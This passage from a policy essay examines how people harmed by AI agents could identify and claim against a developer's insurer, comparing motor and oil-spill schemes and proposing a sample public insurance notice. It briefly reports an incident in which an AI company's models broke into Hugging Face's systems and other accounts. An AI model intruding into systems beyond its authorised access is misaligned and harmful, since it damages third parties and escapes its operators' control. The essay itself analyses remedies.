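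An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers has no label or number plate to identify the company running it. The table shows how well the existing tools would work for AI. The last column assumes that the victim knows an AI agent caused the harm but not which company ran it.

| Tool | Legal source | What the victim must know first | Useful if nobody knows whose AI it was? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
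| Insurance register | EU motor directive, Article 23; US trucking rules, Part 387 | The number plate or company | No |
| Ship's certificate and direct claim | 1992 oil pollution convention, Article VII | The ship | No |
| Disclosure in a lawsuit | US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 | A company to sue | Only if evidence in a case against someone else reveals the owner |
| Request for an insolvent company's policy | Britain's 2010 Act, first schedule | The company, and that it is insolvent | No |
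| Fund for unidentified vehicles | EU motor directive, Article 10 | That a vehicle caused the harm | Yes |
| Public notice after an oil spill | US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | That oil caused the harm | Yes |

The oil spill rule is the most promising of these for AI. After a spill, the government tries to identify the source, so fishermen with ruined nets don't have to work out which tanker leaked. If the government succeeds and the owner accepts the finding, the owner or its guarantor must advertise how to claim. If the government can't find the source, it advertises how to claim from a federal fund.

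An AI version would need an office that received reports from both developers and the people harmed. Hugging Face told law enforcement about its break-in, and Illinois now requires the most advanced developers to report critical incidents. If the same officials received both kinds of report, they might connect a developer's missing agent with damage to someone else's servers. This would be harder if a criminal had run an openly available model at home, because no developer would have a record of the attack.

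A fund could pay while officials searched, but someone has to finance it. Suppose all the drivers in a country are equally risky, 95 percent have insurance, and the fund charges insurers for the harm uninsured drivers cause. Insured drivers then pay about 5 percent more. If only 20 percent of shops with chatbots had insurance, each insured shop would also have to cover four uninsured ones, and a $2,000 premium would rise to $10,000. A fund for AI accidents would therefore need compulsory insurance, a broader tax or a much narrower purpose.

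Slow identification can also leave a claim without cover, because many professional and cyber policies are "claims-made", which means they pay only if the claim arrives while the policy is in force. If an agent damages a company's files in 2026 and the company discovers whose agent it was in 2028, the claim would fall under the developer's 2028 policy rather than its 2026 one. A developer that stopped buying insurance in 2027 might have no cover for the claim. A register of AI cover would have to record which kind of policy each company held, and a compulsory scheme could require insurers to accept claims for several years after a policy ends.

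None of these tools helps someone who doesn't suspect that anything went wrong. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may assume that another candidate was better. That person first needs a notice that the employer used AI. New York City already requires employers to give candidates such a notice for some automated hiring tools. The notice doesn't have to name an insurer, though adding a line to do so would take the employer very little effort.

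### What AI rules make public

American AI bills call for developers to publish a good deal about safety but apparently nothing about insurance. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents to regulators and submit to audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would reward developers for publishing safety reports.

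The AI LEAD Act comes closer to helping injured people. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee requires foreign developers to register and provides for a public registry that a victim could use to find out where to send legal papers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue, which would leave time to trace the AI model involved. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them. The new rule would exempt deployers, so victims relying on it would have to identify a developer. The summary doesn't mention insurance or any other proof that the developer could pay.

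Companies sometimes disclose something about their cover to customers or investors, as ElevenLabs and Anthropic have, but these disclosures don't include instructions for injured people on how to claim.

### A sample notice

The notice below could appear on a developer's website and in a public register. The middle column describes an invented company. The last column shows what Hugging Face could apparently have learned from public sources on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

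| Field | Sample entry | Public information about OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insured company | Example AI and its subsidiaries | OpenAI had identified itself |
| Insurer and claims contact | Example Mutual, claims department, with address and telephone number | None; the press had named only a broker, Aon |
| Policy number and dates | EM-1042, 1 January to 31 December 2026, for claims made in that period | None |
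| Activities covered | Training, testing, release and use by customers | None |
| Harm covered | Injury, property damage, and the cost of restoring other people's data and systems | "Emerging AI risks", with no details |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate harm by the company's managers; war | None |
| Limit | At least $100 million for all claims in the year, with legal costs paid separately | Reportedly up to $300 million |
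| How to claim | Send the insurer the date, a description of the harm and any records; expect a reply within 30 days | No published procedure |
| Where to check | The AI regulator's register | No such register |

The field on legal costs matters because in some policies the insurer's legal costs reduce the limit, so a $10 million policy that has already paid $4 million to lawyers has only $6 million left for victims. Hugging Face could have learned from the line about activities whether OpenAI's policy covered a test that went wrong or only products OpenAI had sold.

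The notice would have been useless in the first days after the attack, because even with a register of every developer's insurance, Hugging Face would not have known which entry to open. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, the company couldn't say whether somebody had tricked a commercial model into attacking or had run an openly available one. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that the company still hadn't publicly blamed anyone.

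If there had been a notice with an address for claims, Hugging Face could have sent a claim there once OpenAI had come forward. But the notice would have helped it only a little, because it was already in contact with OpenAI and could afford lawyers. It would have been more useful to the owners of the four accounts that OpenAI's models had entered on other services, who might have been individuals or small businesses with no idea how to approach OpenAI's insurer.

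The notice wouldn't settle who was liable, or whether Hugging Face's own cyber policy covered the attack, and any claim could still remain private.

### The case against publishing cover

Companies have long worried that visible insurance attracts lawsuits. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* cites a 2018 study by Dain Donelson, Justin Hopkins and Christopher Yust of companies that had to reveal what they paid for directors' and officers' insurance. According to the memo, disclosure led courts to dismiss a larger share of shareholder suits, and plaintiffs won less often but received more when they did. The memo presents this as a sign that visible insurance attracts weak cases.

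The finding is a reason for caution, but it doesn't easily apply to AI accidents. Law firms that bring shareholder suits can choose among thousands of listed companies, and they may use a high premium to identify the ones an insurer considers likely to lose. The neighbour whose car burned isn't choosing among defendants, and the sample notice doesn't include the premium.

The memo also cites a 1993 paper by Robert MacCoun of RAND as evidence that injured people and their lawyers prefer to sue defendants with "deep pockets". That evidence concerns wealth in general. People already know that the largest AI developers are rich, so publishing their insurance would probably make little difference to how often they are sued. Publishing small companies' insurance would make more difference.

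Disclosure can also lead people to pursue good claims they would otherwise drop. Suppose the family whose house burned down has a strong case worth $1.4 million, and a lawyer would charge a third of whatever they collect. If the shop seems to own only $50,000, the lawyer can earn at most about $17,000, which might not cover the work. If the lawyer knows the shop also has a $1 million policy, the possible fee rises to $350,000. A lawyer with a weak case would also be tempted to sue, and an insurer might pay a small sum to settle. Courts can limit that by dismissing weak cases early, but they can't help a family that never sues.

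In US federal trials, lawyers may not use a defendant's insurance as evidence of carelessness. Jurors may talk about insurance anyway. The memo says the best mock-jury research found at most a weak or inconsistent effect on the size of awards.

The gang behind the HardBit ransomware has asked victims for details of their cyber insurance so that it could set a ransom the insurer would pay. A public register that listed every company's ransom cover would give criminals this information. The notice should therefore describe only cover for harm to other people. This is difficult because cyber policies often combine that cover with ransom cover, and some AI cover is an addition to a cyber policy.

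One solution is to publish the minimum cover that the law requires and reveal the actual limit only to someone with a plausible claim. New York's company law makes a similar compromise for directors' insurance by requiring corporations to tell shareholders the insurer's name and the cost, but not the limit. An injured person mainly needs to know whom to contact, and can learn the exact limit later. If insurance is voluntary, there is no legal minimum to publish, so the notice could give a broad range, such as $1 million to $10 million.

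A notice could also mislead people about safety. According to the memo, a company might present its policy as evidence of careful work, even if the insurer never inspected anything. If the hardware shop put "fully insured AI" next to its chatbot, customers might trust the advice about paint strippers more than they should. The notice should say that insurance pays for some kinds of harm and isn't a safety certificate.

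Most people would ignore the notice. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found in 2014 that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. This is a good argument against relying on the notice to change what customers buy, but someone whose house has burned down has a much stronger reason to read it than a shopper does.

The notice therefore has to be easy to find after an accident. A developer could put it on the page where people report security problems, and a deployer could include it in replies to complaints about injury or damage. The neighbour wrote first to the hardware shop, so the shop's reply would be a natural place to name the insurer.
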